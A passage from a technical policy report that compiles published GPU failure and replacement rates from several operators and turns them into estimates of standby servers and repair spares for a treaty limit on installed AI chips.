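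The 2% covers only faults that crashed a server. IBM puts GPU failures that left the server running in a separate category, along with corrupted GPU memory and bad power feeds. One job on 768 GPUs suddenly ran almost three times slower because one of its 96 servers had a faulty power card. That server had reduced its own power to protect the GPUs, and the other 95 had to wait for it. IBM's most common fault, a slow PCIe connection, disappeared after a reset at least 95% of the time.

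IBM keeps about 10% of its servers as a buffer, which would cover five months of crashes at the average rate. That seems like a lot, but the buffer also has to cover faults that do not crash a server, and vendor repairs may take a long time.

Among these operators, the Chinese phone maker vivo, which has a cluster of thousands of GPUs, reports the largest improvement. According to vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), it cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by dealing with recurring problems such as memory errors. The report does not say what the percentages are a share of. The rate fell from 20 to 1 per 1,000 servers per day if they are a share of servers, or from 160 to 8 if they are a share of GPUs, assuming eight GPUs per server.

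A training run by vivo makes the first reading more likely. It used 2,048 GPUs for 139 hours without an interruption. Assuming eight GPUs per server, a rate of 1 would give about 1.5 failures in that time, with a 23% chance of none. A rate of 8 would give about 12 failures, and a run with none would be almost impossible.

However, vivo's records showed that servers that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so it kept them out of its large runs. The run may therefore have had a lower failure rate than the whole cluster. A government should also expect operators to want extra hardware to replace repaired servers that they no longer trust.

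Data on chips from companies other than Nvidia are scarce. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei handles faults in its Ascend chips, which it grades from 1 (no action needed) to 6 (the chip is fully isolated). The paper gives no failure rate for Ascend. It cites earlier work that found one failure every 7.9 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about 24 per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware failures in 2–5% of servers a month. The second range matches IBM's numbers and probably comes from them. If so, the paper presents IBM's worst month as the top of a normal range and describes crashes as hardware failures in general.

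Borrill quotes an availability of 99.98% for the fourth generation of Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, which is about 105 minutes of downtime a year for each pod (a large group of linked chips). Google can use optical switches to route around broken parts, so chips could fail quite often without causing much downtime. An availability figure therefore can't be used to work out how many spares are needed.

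### Excluded servers that still work

Lablup's study covers a cluster of 63 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200s, the generation after the H100. In late 2025 the AI company Upstage used 60 of the servers to train a 102-billion-parameter language model, and the other three were spare.

Lablup recorded 17 failures over 55 days. Five involved the links between GPUs in the same server, which account for only 1.7% of failures in Minder's breakdown. At that share, 17 failures would include 0.3 link faults on average, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Either the newer links fail more often, or Lablup's monitoring, which relies on error codes from the GPU driver, detects link faults more reliably.

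The error codes miss some failures. In one GPU, 254 rows of memory went bad over the 55 days. The chip replaced each with a spare row, as it should, and the driver never reported an error. The server then stopped recognising the GPU, and the operators swapped out the GPU.

Lablup also checked which of the 63 servers the operators left out of 224 training sessions over 73 days. Three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. The operators suspected that these three were slow and mostly kept them out on purpose by giving them separate small jobs. Those jobs ran on gpu074 for all of the time it was excluded, on gpu086 for 97% and on gpu119 for 69%.

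An error code tied ten GPU failures to particular servers, none of them among the three. The server gpu085 had two of these failures in one day, but small jobs covered only 4% of its time outside the large job. The scheduler had mostly just picked 60 other servers.

The operators may have been right about some of the slow servers, but they had no speed measurements for each training step and could only compare sessions. Lablup also cites a study of other clusters that attributes most slowdowns to uneven workloads and software pauses rather than faulty hardware.

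An inspector therefore couldn't treat a server's absence from the main training job as proof that it was broken. In this cluster, the most frequently excluded servers were running other work, so under a treaty their chips should count as in service. If a country could declare such servers defective and count them as spares, it would add working chips to its allowance.

### The rates side by side

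The table converts the published figures to failures per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server and 30-day months. Except for Meta's research clusters, the rates are calculated from published numbers.

| Operator and data | Rate | What the source counts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 run | 3.8 | Unexpected interruptions of one job, including software bugs |
| Meta, job on about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | Unexpected interruptions of one job, including software bugs |
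| Meta, research cluster RSC-1 | 6.5 | Servers going down, or large jobs crashing soon after a critical alarm |
| Meta, research cluster RSC-2 | 2.3 | The same |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 1.3 | Incidents resolved by withdrawing machines |
| ByteDance, one-month job | 2.2 | Incidents resolved by withdrawing machines |
| ByteDance, data-corruption study | 0.1 | Silent data corruption only |
| Alibaba, typical 128 GPUs | 9–63 | Failures of any kind, mostly transient |
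| Alibaba, network | 0.15 | Failed links between servers and switches only |
| IBM, two-year average | 0.7 | Server crashes |
| IBM, worst month | 1.7 | Server crashes |
| vivo, at first | 20 | "Daily failure rate", read as a share of servers |
| vivo, later | 1 | The same |
| Lablup's 504-GPU cluster | 4.9 | Failure events in the monitoring records |
| Lablup's 504-GPU cluster | 6.6 | Training runs that ended abnormally |
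| Earlier work cited by Huawei | 24 | Failures, not defined further |

Even without the two rows that cover a single kind of fault, the rates range from 0.7 to 63, a factor of 90. Much of this variation comes from what each operator counts as a failure. IBM counts a server only if it crashes, while Alibaba's figure includes errors that a restart fixes. If 27–37% of Alibaba's failures are hardware faults, counting only those reduces its lowest rate from 13 times IBM's average to about four or five times.

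The 504-GPU cluster shows most clearly how the failure rate depends on what is counted, because all the counts cover the same hardware over the same 55 days. Lablup reports 14 periods of downtime, 17 failure events, 21 failures of individual servers (several can fail in one period of downtime) and 23 runs that ended abnormally, which give rates of 4.0, 4.9, 6.1 and 6.6. If a treaty granted spares in proportion to "failures" without defining the word, this operator could honestly claim 64% more spares by counting abnormal run endings than by counting periods of downtime.

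Reported failure rates also depend on when they were measured and which servers were counted. vivo's rate fell by a factor of 20 as its engineers fixed recurring problems. A company that screens its servers before a large run will report fewer failures in that run than across its whole fleet. Small samples add some noise, but far too little to explain a tenfold difference. Lablup's count of 17 events would typically vary by about four in either direction by chance.

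The most comparable figures come from the two ByteDance jobs and Meta's Llama run, because all three ran on thousands of Hopper GPUs. Meta's 32,000-GPU job is similar. These four rates range from 1.3 to 3.8, or about 17 to 47 failures a day for the example fleet. A government could reasonably start from that range for H100s in eight-GPU servers. It should not apply it to Nvidia's newer rack-sized systems, in which 72 GPUs work as one unit, because none of these sources covers them.

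## How many failures end with a chip being replaced

At the failure rates of Meta's and ByteDance's large jobs, the example fleet would have 17 to 47 failures a day, but most of them would not lead to a chip being replaced. The best evidence for this comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 16,642 serious GPU errors on Delta and 3,359 jobs that failed within 20 seconds of such an error, while Delta's staff replaced six GPUs.

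A spares limit depends on the six, so a government needs to know which faults end with a new chip.

### Which remedy clears which fault

Operators try the simplest remedies first. The table sorts Delta's main errors by the remedy that usually clears them. It covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days.

| Usual remedy | Typical fault | A100 errors | H100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the program | The program tries to use memory it may not access | 8,863 | 1,737 |
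| Reset the chip | The chip cannot correct a memory error | 34 | 24 |
| Reset the chip or reboot the server | The chip's system processor stops responding, or a link between GPUs fails | 5,779 | 3 |
| Reboot the server or reseat the chip | The server can no longer detect the chip | 10 | 0 |
| Replace the chip | The chip will not start, or repeatedly fails to repair its memory | 4 chips | 2 chips |

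Illegal memory accesses, which usually come from software, account for 60% of the A100 errors and 95% of the H100 errors. ByteDance traced two-thirds of its similar cases to users' code. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Delta, found that such errors often disappear when the program tries again. When a server loses contact with a chip, the cause is often a loose connection. The table omits faults in network cables and disks, which do not require replacing a GPU.

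The length of an outage is no better a guide to whether a chip was replaced. In one published log, a memory error put an H100 server out of use for 19 hours. In another, a fault in an A100's system processor caused a 23-hour outage. A third outage, after another H100 memory error, lasted two minutes. All three ended with a reset or reboot, with the same chips still in the server. The two memory errors happened five days apart on the same server, gh083, but the logs do not show whether the same GPU was at fault.

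### How a chip runs out of spare memory

The H100 has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor, and this memory is organised into banks and rows. An error-correcting code repairs a single wrong bit without disturbing the program. If two bits are wrong, the code can only detect the error, and the program typically crashes, according to *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping* by Crusoe, which rents out GPU servers.

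According to Nvidia (2023), the chip and its driver then stop the program that hit the bad data, so that the error does not spread, and mark the surrounding block of memory as unusable while other programs carry on. At the next reset, the chip permanently swaps the bad row for a spare built in at the factory, a process called row remapping.

The chip reports a remapping failure in any of three situations:

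- The bank has already replaced eight rows after uncorrectable errors.
- The row with the new error is itself a replacement.
- The chip has already replaced 512 rows in total.

If Nvidia's diagnostic software then confirms the failure, the chip qualifies for return.

Random errors would almost never use up a chip's spare rows. Delta's H100s averaged one uncorrectable memory error per chip every 88,768 hours, or about ten years, and the chip in Nvidia's worked example has 640 banks. Nine random errors in the same bank are practically impossible at that rate. A chip that uses up its spare rows must have a defect that keeps producing errors in one place, so the number of replacements depends on how many chips have such defects and only loosely on the total number of errors.

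Nvidia has a separate rule for the small, fast memory on the processor itself. Background radiation occasionally corrupts this memory in healthy chips, so Nvidia no longer accepts a chip for return after a single uncorrectable error and instead requires more than four. Nvidia sets these return thresholds itself and has a financial interest in setting them high. If it changed a threshold, the replacement rate would change even if the hardware stayed the same. Operators may also lose confidence in a chip well before it qualifies for return.

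The H100's rates may not apply to its successors. According to Nvidia's *RAS Repair*, some newer Blackwell chips also have spare memory channels. After two remappings in one bank, the next uncorrectable error there makes the chip try to swap in a whole spare channel. If this works as Nvidia describes, fewer Blackwell chips should need replacing for memory faults.

### What Delta's staff replaced

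Delta serves university researchers, and only 2% of its jobs use five or more GPUs. Each of its H100s shares a module, the GH200, with an Nvidia CPU, and each server has four modules. Cui and colleagues took errors from system logs, merged identical messages that arrived within five seconds of each other, and matched them with the scheduler's record of failed jobs.

When a GPU fault needs attention, the staff stop sending new jobs to the server, wait for running jobs to finish, reboot the server and run a health check. They return the server to service if it passes. Otherwise, they test the GPU further and replace it if necessary. The average outage was 0.9 hours for A100 servers and 2.2 hours for H100 servers.

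The staff replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s that had uncorrectable memory errors and remapping failures. The annual replacement rate was 0.4% for the A100s (95% interval 0.1% to 0.9%) and 0.8% for the H100s (95% interval 0.1% to 3.0%). The H100 interval is wide because only two H100s were replaced.

Delta's H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors. The chips remapped 16 of them and failed to remap the other eight. The staff replaced one chip for every 12 errors. If they had replaced a chip after every error, the annual replacement rate would have been 9.9%, close to the 11% that results from counting every GPU event in Meta's Llama 3 run as a lost chip.

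The earlier Delta study found that a few bad chips caused most of the errors, as with Meta's "lemon" servers. It covered 1,168 GPUs, including a cheaper model, the A40, over 855 days. Servers ran for an average of 67 hours between errors, or 190 hours when the researchers excluded the worst chips for each type of error.

No one removed those chips, so the 190 hours are a projection. A chip can also have the most errors because no one has reset it. During Delta's testing period, one memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring alerted staff to reset the GPU. *Story of Two GPUs*, which begins after the testing period and leaves out the A40s, does not repeat the calculation. It gives 154 hours between errors for A100 servers and 292 for H100 servers.

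### Why the published counts can be too high or too low

Interruption counts overstate replacements because resets clear many faults and one bad chip can cause many interruptions, as Meta's data-corruption cases showed. However, the counts miss chips that operators replace without a job being interrupted.

Some replaced chips fail at installation or in tests between jobs. Delta's staff replaced hardware during the testing period, and the count of six GPUs excludes those swaps. Technicians also remove working chips when they replace a whole eight-GPU baseboard to fix one faulty GPU. If they handled one replacement in ten that way, the average replacement would remove 1.7 chips (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8), and a count of faulty chips would understate the number removed by 41%.

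Operators may also remove chips that have not failed yet. *Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used four months of data from production GPUs to train models that predict failures, and raised the share of correct warnings from 46% to 84%. If an operator removed every chip the best version flagged, about one in six of those removed would not have been about to fail. The data cannot provide a replacement rate, because the paper defines a failure by its visible effect on users, whatever the cause.

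A defective chip can also stay in service unnoticed. In *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, simulated permanent chip defects in 7,664 training runs. Training usually tolerated rare errors, but some defects ruined it even at moderate error rates. A chip with a tolerable defect would not interrupt the job, so it would be missing from Meta's figures until someone tested it.

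The best check would be the number of chips that cloud companies return and manufacturers accept, but the published failure studies do not report it. Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, write that with more than 10,000 GPUs, "a 0.01% failure rate is a daily guarantee". If 0.01% is a daily rate, it equals 3.7% a year. However, the figure is a vendor's illustration from a talk summary, and what they count as a failure may need only a reboot.

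### Early failures, ageing and bad batches

Tyagi and colleagues distinguish three causes of permanent faults. A chip may leave the factory with a defect that the tests missed, it may have a weak spot that fails in the first months of use, or it may wear out as its transistors and wiring degrade. Training is demanding enough to expose defects that a factory stress test would probably miss.

Before Delta's A100 system went into regular operation, the whole machine averaged one serious error every nine minutes. Afterwards it averaged one every 1.4 hours. A new cluster can therefore need many replacements in its first months, but errors may have fallen mostly because staff fixed software, so replacements did not necessarily fall tenfold too.

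Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the A100s' error rate over the 895 days (about two and a half years) of regular operation, so chips of that generation seem to last at least that long without wearing out in large numbers. It is unclear whether that holds in the fifth or sixth year.

Researchers have studied older machines such as the Titan supercomputer, which used Nvidia K20X GPUs launched in 2012. Liu and colleagues consider those studies a limited guide to modern clusters, because the chips are old and scientific computing loads them differently than AI does. Nvidia also introduced row remapping, which repairs memory defects, only with the A100's generation, so a defect that an H100 can repair might have ended a Titan chip's service life.

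Bad production batches would not occur at a steady rate. If 5,000 chips in the example fleet came from one defective batch and the owner had to return them all in the same year, that year's replacement rate would rise by five percentage points. The rates below do not account for such a batch, and an allowance large enough to cover one would be far too large in years without one.

### Three annual replacement rates

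Data from Delta can refine the estimates from Meta's two training runs. The next table assumes that one in 12 memory errors leads to a chip being replaced, as on Delta, and that errors in on-chip memory or the system processor never do. It counts every fault in the chip's computing or cooling as a lost chip. For data corruption, it counts one lost chip per event in the Llama run and one for each of the seven servers at fault in the newer run. It also counts every PCIe event as a lost chip, which is certainly too many because faulty drives caused some of them.

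| Cause | Llama 3 run, events | Llama 3 run, chips | 32,000-GPU job, events | 32,000-GPU job, chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 6 | 155 | 13 |
| Faulty GPU or GPU compute | 148 | 148 | 50 | 50 |
| On-chip memory | 19 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| System processor | 17 | 0 | not listed | 0 |
| Data corruption | 6 | 6 | 37 | 7 |
| Thermal | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| PCIe | not listed | 0 | 122 | 122 |
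| Total | 268 | 166 | 373 | 193 |
| Share of installed chips per year | 11% | 6.8% | 5.8% | 3.0% |

The calculations in the rest of this report use three rates based on these results: 3%, 6% and 11%.

| Annual replacement rate | Chips a year in the example fleet | Chips a day | Share of interruptions that cost a chip, at the Llama 3 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 3% | 3,000 | 8 | 17% |
| Middle, 6% | 6,000 | 16 | 35% |
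| High, 11% | 11,000 | 30 | 64% |

The low rate has the most support. It matches the refined estimate for Meta's newer job and the top of the range implied by Delta's H100 replacements. It is also close to 3.5%, the replacement rate that follows from the Llama failure rate if one failure in five requires replacing a chip, as assumed earlier.

The middle rate is a judgement, set between the refined Llama estimate and the unrefined figure for the newer job. Both of those probably count too many chips, but the middle rate is meant to leave room for replacements that the interruption counts miss, such as rejected new chips and whole-board swaps. The high rate is the unrefined Llama figure. It is a ceiling for a fleet in normal operation, although a bad batch or a difficult first few months could exceed it.

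Delta's measured 0.8% would mean about 820 replacements a year in the example fleet, roughly a quarter of the low rate. That measurement rests on two replaced chips, which are too few to base a treaty on, especially as Delta's H100s averaged only 41% utilisation and had liquid cooling. But it is the only direct count of H100 replacements here, and it suggests that even 3% may be generous for a fleet past its early failures. A government with a year of audited repair records from its own clusters should use those instead.

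## How many standby servers a training run needs

Few failures require replacing a chip, but even a fault fixed by a reboot can put a server out of service for hours. Another server has to take its place quickly, because in ordinary synchronous training all the other chips sit idle until it does. The number of standby servers needed therefore depends on how many servers are out of service at the same time, whether or not any of their chips need replacing.

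### ByteDance's rule

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a simple way to choose the number. ByteDance's engineers use past records to estimate the chance that a machine fails on a given day. They treat failures as independent, so the number of machines that fail in a day follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. They then set the number of standbys at the 99th percentile of that distribution, which covers all of a day's failures on at least 99 days out of 100.

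A job on 1,024 machines with a daily failure rate of 0.12%, for instance, loses an average of 1.2 machines a day. The chance of losing more than three in a day is 3.6%, and the chance of losing more than four is 0.9%, so the job needs four standbys.

The engineers list the number of standbys for four job sizes. The last column shows the daily failure rates that would lead to each number, calculated from the binomial formula.

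| Machines in the job | Standbys | Standbys as a share of the job | Failure rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 1.6% | 0.117–0.34% |
| 256 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.058–0.17% |
| 512 | 3 | 0.6% | 0.085–0.16% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.080–0.125% |

Only a daily failure rate between 0.117% and 0.125% fits all four rows, so the engineers probably used about 0.12%, or 1.2 failures per 1,000 machines per day. That is close to the 1.3 calculated from ByteDance's three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, although the machines in this table each held 16 smaller Nvidia chips.

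The share falls from 1.6% to 0.4% because random variation matters less in a large job. If a job becomes four times larger, the average number of failures quadruples, but the typical variation around that average only doubles. In a very large job, the share would approach the daily failure rate.

When more machines fail than the standbys can replace, ByteDance looks for the remaining replacements through its ordinary scheduler and restarts the job once they are ready. The shortage delays the job by minutes if ByteDance has other machines available.

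### Standbys for the example fleet

At a failure rate of 0.12% a day, the example fleet of 12,500 servers would lose an average of 15 a day, and the rule gives 25 standbys. At 0.3% a day, which is within the range Meta and ByteDance reported for their large jobs, the rule gives 52.

Both results assume that the operator can refill the standby pool within a day. ByteDance can probably do that by taking machines from elsewhere on its platform. A country that has put every permitted chip to work can refill its pool only when the withdrawn servers return. If each server is away for five days, the pool has to cover five times the number withdrawn each day.

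| Daily failure rate | Time until a server is replaced | Servers out, on average | Standbys | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | One day | 15 | 25 | 0.2% |
| 0.3% | One day | 38 | 52 | 0.4% |
| 0.12% | Five days | 75 | 96 | 0.8% |
| 0.3% | Five days | 188 | 220 | 1.8% |

Even the most cautious case, in the last row, needs only 1,760 chips. A fleet of a million chips would need nearly the same share (1.6%), because at that size the average accounts for almost all of the pool.

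These figures assume that any standby can replace any server. If the operator divided the fleet into twelve jobs of about 1,024 servers and gave each job its own standbys, it would need 48 standbys at the 0.12% rate instead of 25. If it spread the fleet over five buildings, each with its own pool, it would need 40. Meta's clusters have slow links between buildings, so operators of the largest fleets may well choose separate pools.

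### Failures that come in groups

The binomial formula works only if failures are independent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes simultaneous failures of several machines as extremely rare, but it also considers a switch failure that cuts off 32 machines at once. ByteDance puts the probability of this below 1%, outside the 99th percentile, and keeps no standbys for it. Covering it would take 32 standbys, a quarter of the number of machines in a 128-machine job.

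That choice looks reasonable for the example fleet. Suppose each group of 32 servers depends on one switch, and switches fail at the rate Alibaba reported, 0.051% a month. The fleet would then have about 390 switches and lose one every five months, or on 0.7% of days. A fleet of a million chips would lose one about every 15 days, too often for the operator to leave such failures out. The operator could cover them with 32 more standby servers or, since the servers behind a failed switch still work, with a few spare switches, which a chip treaty need not limit.

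When a job stalls, ByteDance withdraws a whole group of about eight machines, which also breaks the assumption that machines drop out independently. One withdrawal removes about twice as many machines as the four standbys for a 1,024-machine job.

At the rates of ByteDance's three-month job, the example fleet would lose 29 servers on an average day. This is barely twice as many as in the first row of the table, but the losses would be bunched together. The fleet would need about 60 standbys to cover 99% of days, more than double the 25 from the simple rule. If servers took five days to return, it would need just over 200. Roughly 40% of the withdrawn servers would still work, so faster testing would return them to service sooner without any new hardware.

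### Racks of 72 linked chips

One broken chip in an H100 server takes at most seven healthy ones out of the job. In Nvidia's newer racks, 72 chips share the fastest links, and a job can use them as one group through tensor parallelism. The chips in such a group split the arithmetic of each layer of the model and exchange partial results at every layer, so none of them can continue without the others.

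Training runs faster when more GPUs share fast links, but each failure can then idle more of them. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) compared group sizes on a 480-billion-parameter model with 32,000 GPUs and found that each chip reached 87% utilisation in groups of 32 but 68% in groups of eight. It also calculated that, in a job using groups of 64, having 0.1% of the GPUs out of action cuts the available share of the cluster to 94%, though elsewhere it puts the loss at nearly 10%, or about 3,000 GPUs. The 94% figure is consistent with simple arithmetic. In a cluster of about 32,800 GPUs, 0.1% is 33 chips, and if each is in a different group, 33 groups of 64 stand idle, or 6.4% of the cluster. With eight-chip servers the loss would be 0.8%.

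Arfeen and colleagues estimate that an operator would need 2,500 spare GPUs, or 7.6% of the number in use, to keep such a job at full size. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need 7,600 spares, compared with 200 to 1,760 in the calculations for H100 servers.

The estimate is probably too high for ordinary operation, because many hardware faults clear with a reset and some are in cables or other parts. The simulation takes Meta's Llama 3 interruption rate, treats 78% of the interruptions as hardware faults, and keeps each faulty GPU out for three or five days. For 81% of the simulated time, more than 0.1% of GPUs are out. If only the chips that need replacing were out for five days, about 13 to 27 would be out at once at the low and middle replacement rates (3% and 6% a year), idling 2.6% to 5.3% of the cluster. However, the newer racks have more parts and may fail more often than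 H100 servers. At three times the Llama rate, simulated availability falls to 80%.

The remedy in the paper's title lets a damaged group continue with the chips it has left. A group that has lost two of its 64 chips splits each layer 62 ways and takes a slightly smaller share of the data. The main difficulty is that its chips then hold different pieces of the model from their counterparts in healthy groups, so the software has to rearrange the gradients before and after each exchange. In a prototype, this slowed healthy groups by less than 1%. In simulations, throughput fell 3% even with very many failed chips, and less than 1% if the rack could give the surviving chips extra power. Four of the six authors work at Nvidia, which sells the racks, and the smaller throughput loss depends on a rack design they have only proposed. Still, if the software works as described, an operator of linked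 racks would need few or no standbys.

Repairing the rack quickly is cheaper than keeping standby chips. An operator with a working chip on the shelf can replace the failed one and return all 64 chips in the rack to service. For these systems, a modest allowance of shelf spares could replace thousands of standby chips.

### What operators keep in practice

Small clusters keep a much larger share of their servers on standby than the rule suggests for big ones. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter open model on 60 servers, each with eight A100s. The team kept another four servers on standby, or 6.7% of the number in use. When a server failed, they swapped in one of the four and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

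The K2 team had hardware problems almost every week. One failure a week among 60 servers is a failure rate of 0.24% per server per day. If the team could replace a failed server within a day, the binomial rule would give one standby server. It would give four if each failed server were out for about a week. The team trained on rented machines in Nvidia's cloud and may have had to wait that long for replacements, or it may have been cautious. The team's list of hardware failures includes full disks and cloud outages, which standby servers would not fix.

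Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of up to 2,144 accelerators of a type so new that many of their faults had no documented error codes. The largest jobs used 2,048 accelerators, which left 96, or 4.7% of the job's size, for everything else. The paper reports in one passage that about 5% of resources went unused, mainly because users held backup capacity, and in another that 3.37% was reserved for backups. The figures differ because the larger one also includes the roughly 2% of accelerators that were out of service. In July 2025, 97.82% of the accelerators were available and 94.45% were doing useful work, a difference of 3.37 points.

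Users had good reason to hold backups at first. The cluster, with more than 1,600 accelerators, averaged 5.52 disruptions a day in its early months. Assuming eight chips per server, that is about 27 per 1,000 servers per day, seven times the Llama 3 rate. At that rate, a 256-server job would need 14 standbys even if each lost server came back within a day.

| Cluster | Servers in the job | Standbys or spare servers | Share of the job |
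|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Lablup's cluster | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| *SIGMA*, if servers hold eight chips | 256 | 12, including broken ones | 4.7% |
| ByteDance's rule | 1,024 | 4 | 0.4% |

IBM's 10% buffer and the 10–20% in Google's guide are higher still, but both may include more than standby servers. A government that treated K2's 6.7% as normal would allow the example fleet 6,700 spare chips, nearly four times the most cautious result of the binomial rule.

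#### Faster recycling

The same Microsoft cluster shows how much the return time matters. *SIGMA* reports in its overview that the average time to return a faulty server to use fell from 116 hours to 12. A more detailed table shows it falling from 55.5 hours in March 2025 to about 5 hours in July and August, but the lower figures are for the best case, in which a replacement is immediately available.

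For the example fleet at 0.3% failures a day, these times lead to the following pools:

| Time to return a server | Standbys |
|---|---|
| 116 hours | 214 |
| 55.5 hours | 109 |
| 12 hours | 29 |
| 5 hours | 15 |

The 5 hours is the time to replace a faulty machine, not to repair it. When the platform finds a serious hardware fault, it automatically opens a ticket, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, moves the work to a healthy machine and repairs the broken one separately. The cluster can return to full size in hours because Azure keeps working machines outside it. An inspector who counted only the cluster's own standbys would miss those machines, so a national limit has to cover the provider's whole stock.

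### Delta's projection of 5–20%

The highest published estimate from a study of real failures comes from the Delta supercomputer. In the first version of their study, Cui and colleagues projected that large jobs would need 5–20% more GPUs than they use, or 5,000 to 20,000 extra chips in the example fleet. The revised version, which covers only A100s and H100s and leaves out the testing period, lowers the figure to 5%.

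That version simulates a month-long job that uses all 608 of Delta's H100s at once. Servers fail at rates based on the error logs, and each failure takes a server out for 2.2 hours. To have enough working GPUs 99.9% of the time, the job needs 31 extra GPUs. If recovery takes five minutes instead, it needs about 12 extra, or 2%.

The 5% is partly due to the failure rate, because Cui and colleagues conservatively assume that every critical GPU error interrupts its server. Delta's H100 servers averaged 292 hours between errors, or 82 errors per 1,000 servers per day, which is more than 20 times the Llama 3 interruption rate. Most of the H100 errors were illegal memory accesses, which usually come from software and can't be prevented by standby servers. At the Llama 3 rate, with the same 2.2 hours and 99.9% target, the binomial rule gives two standby servers with four GPUs each, a quarter of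 the simulated number.

The simulated job also fills only 152 servers with its 608 GPUs, so it has to keep a large share in reserve to cover a few unlucky failures. With Delta's pessimistic error rate per GPU and the same recovery time and target, the example fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 230 standby servers, or 1.8%, rather than the simulated 5%.

The 99.9% target is also a choice. A commercial operator might pay to meet it, and the study estimates that 5% extra servers would cost more than $1 million a month for a 1,000-server cluster. A treaty has no reason to guarantee that a training run almost never pauses.

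### Training that continues without the failed server

Meta's method of dividing a cluster into replicas reduces the computing lost when a server is missing, because only the damaged replica stops. Salpekar and colleagues had to solve two problems to make this work. The first is that ordinary communication software fixes the list of participants at the start, and changing it means restarting every GPU. Meta's version uses the servers' CPUs to manage who takes part, while the GPUs still move the data. The second is that a returning replica has fallen behind. It copies a saved state of the model from other GPUs while the healthy replicas work on the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the sum of the other replicas' gradients, and makes the same update as they do, so all replicas match again.

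Meta's test split 98,304 GPUs into twelve replicas of 8,192 each. Waiting for a replacement server would idle one replica, or one-twelfth of the cluster, instead of all of it.

Standbys are still worthwhile. At 0.3% failures a day, the example fleet has about 38 failures. If the operator took five minutes to find each replacement, which is Meta's upper figure for restarting a whole job through the ordinary scheduler, synchronous training would lose 13% of the day, equivalent to 13,000 chips. With twelve replicas the loss would be about 1,100 chips, still more than the 416 in 52 standby servers. The standbys would tie up more chips than they save only if the operator could find a replacement in less than two minutes. An operator with no other servers could break up one replica and use its machines as replacements for the other eleven, but that would take a twelfth of the fleet out of training.

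Researchers also disagree about whether a job can safely run with a replica missing. Arfeen and colleagues reject the idea because it would change the amount of data per step, which they say must stay fixed in the standard training method. Salpekar and colleagues tested it and found no significant effect on the quality of the finished model, although training varied more along the way. They tested quality on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated to the full cluster. If they are right, an operator with too few standbys would train more slowly for a while but would not have to stop.

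### Should standby servers count as installed?

The case for exempting standbys is that they do no training while they wait, and operators who had to count them would give up working chips to keep them. Small fleets would lose the largest share. K2's four standbys took up 6% of its 64 servers, while a fleet of 12,500 servers would give up 0.2–1.8%. A country with linked racks might have to set aside several per cent until better software arrives. Operators might keep too few standbys as a result, and their runs would stall more often.

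The argument for counting standby servers is that they can start work quickly. ByteDance's standbys are already checked and loaded with software, and they poll a central controller for the instruction to begin. The operator could therefore put every exempt standby to work with a single instruction. An exemption would also need a ceiling, and published figures could support very different ones: 25 servers for the example fleet from ByteDance's rule, 6.7% from K2, or 20% from the first version of the Delta study, which a government that wanted a reserve would choose.

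Counting standbys as installed is the better rule. Standbys take up less than 2% of a large fleet's chips, and an operator can choose how many to keep without approval because each one leaves it fewer chips for training. If negotiators think 2% is too much to ask, they can raise the main limit for the example fleet from 100,000 to 102,000 chips. The extra chips would still be counted from the start, and inspectors would not have to decide which servers are really on standby.

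## How many chips sit in repair or on the shelf

Because standby servers count towards the main limit, a spares sub-limit only has to cover chips in repair and on the shelf. In the 1960s, the US Air Force had to work out how many spare aircraft parts to stock, and the mathematics its researchers used also works for chips.

### The average number in repair

At the middle replacement rate of 6% a year, technicians remove 16.4 chips a day from the example fleet of 100,000. If every repair takes exactly 30 days, the chips in repair today are the ones they removed in the past 30 days, which comes to 493. In general:

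average chips in repair = fleet × annual replacement rate × turnaround in days ÷ 365

Variation in repair times doesn't change the average number of chips in repair. According to Palm's theorem, which Vatn (2022) explains in *Spare part optimization*, the number of parts in repair follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent random events, with a mean equal to the failure rate multiplied by the mean repair time. The theorem assumes that parts fail at random and at a steady rate, and that a technician is always free to start on the next one. *The (S − 1, S) Inventory Policy Under Compound Poisson Demand* extends the result to failures that come in batches, where again only the mean repair time matters. A workshop that returns half its chips after 10 days and half after 50 therefore needs the same pool of spares as one that always takes 30.

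The table applies the formula to the three replacement rates and three turnaround times, with the number of chips for the example fleet in brackets.

| Annual replacement rate | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 3% | 0.12% (115) | 0.25% (247) | 0.49% (493) |
| Middle, 6% | 0.23% (230) | 0.49% (493) | 0.99% (986) |
| High, 11% | 0.42% (422) | 0.90% (904) | 1.81% (1,808) |

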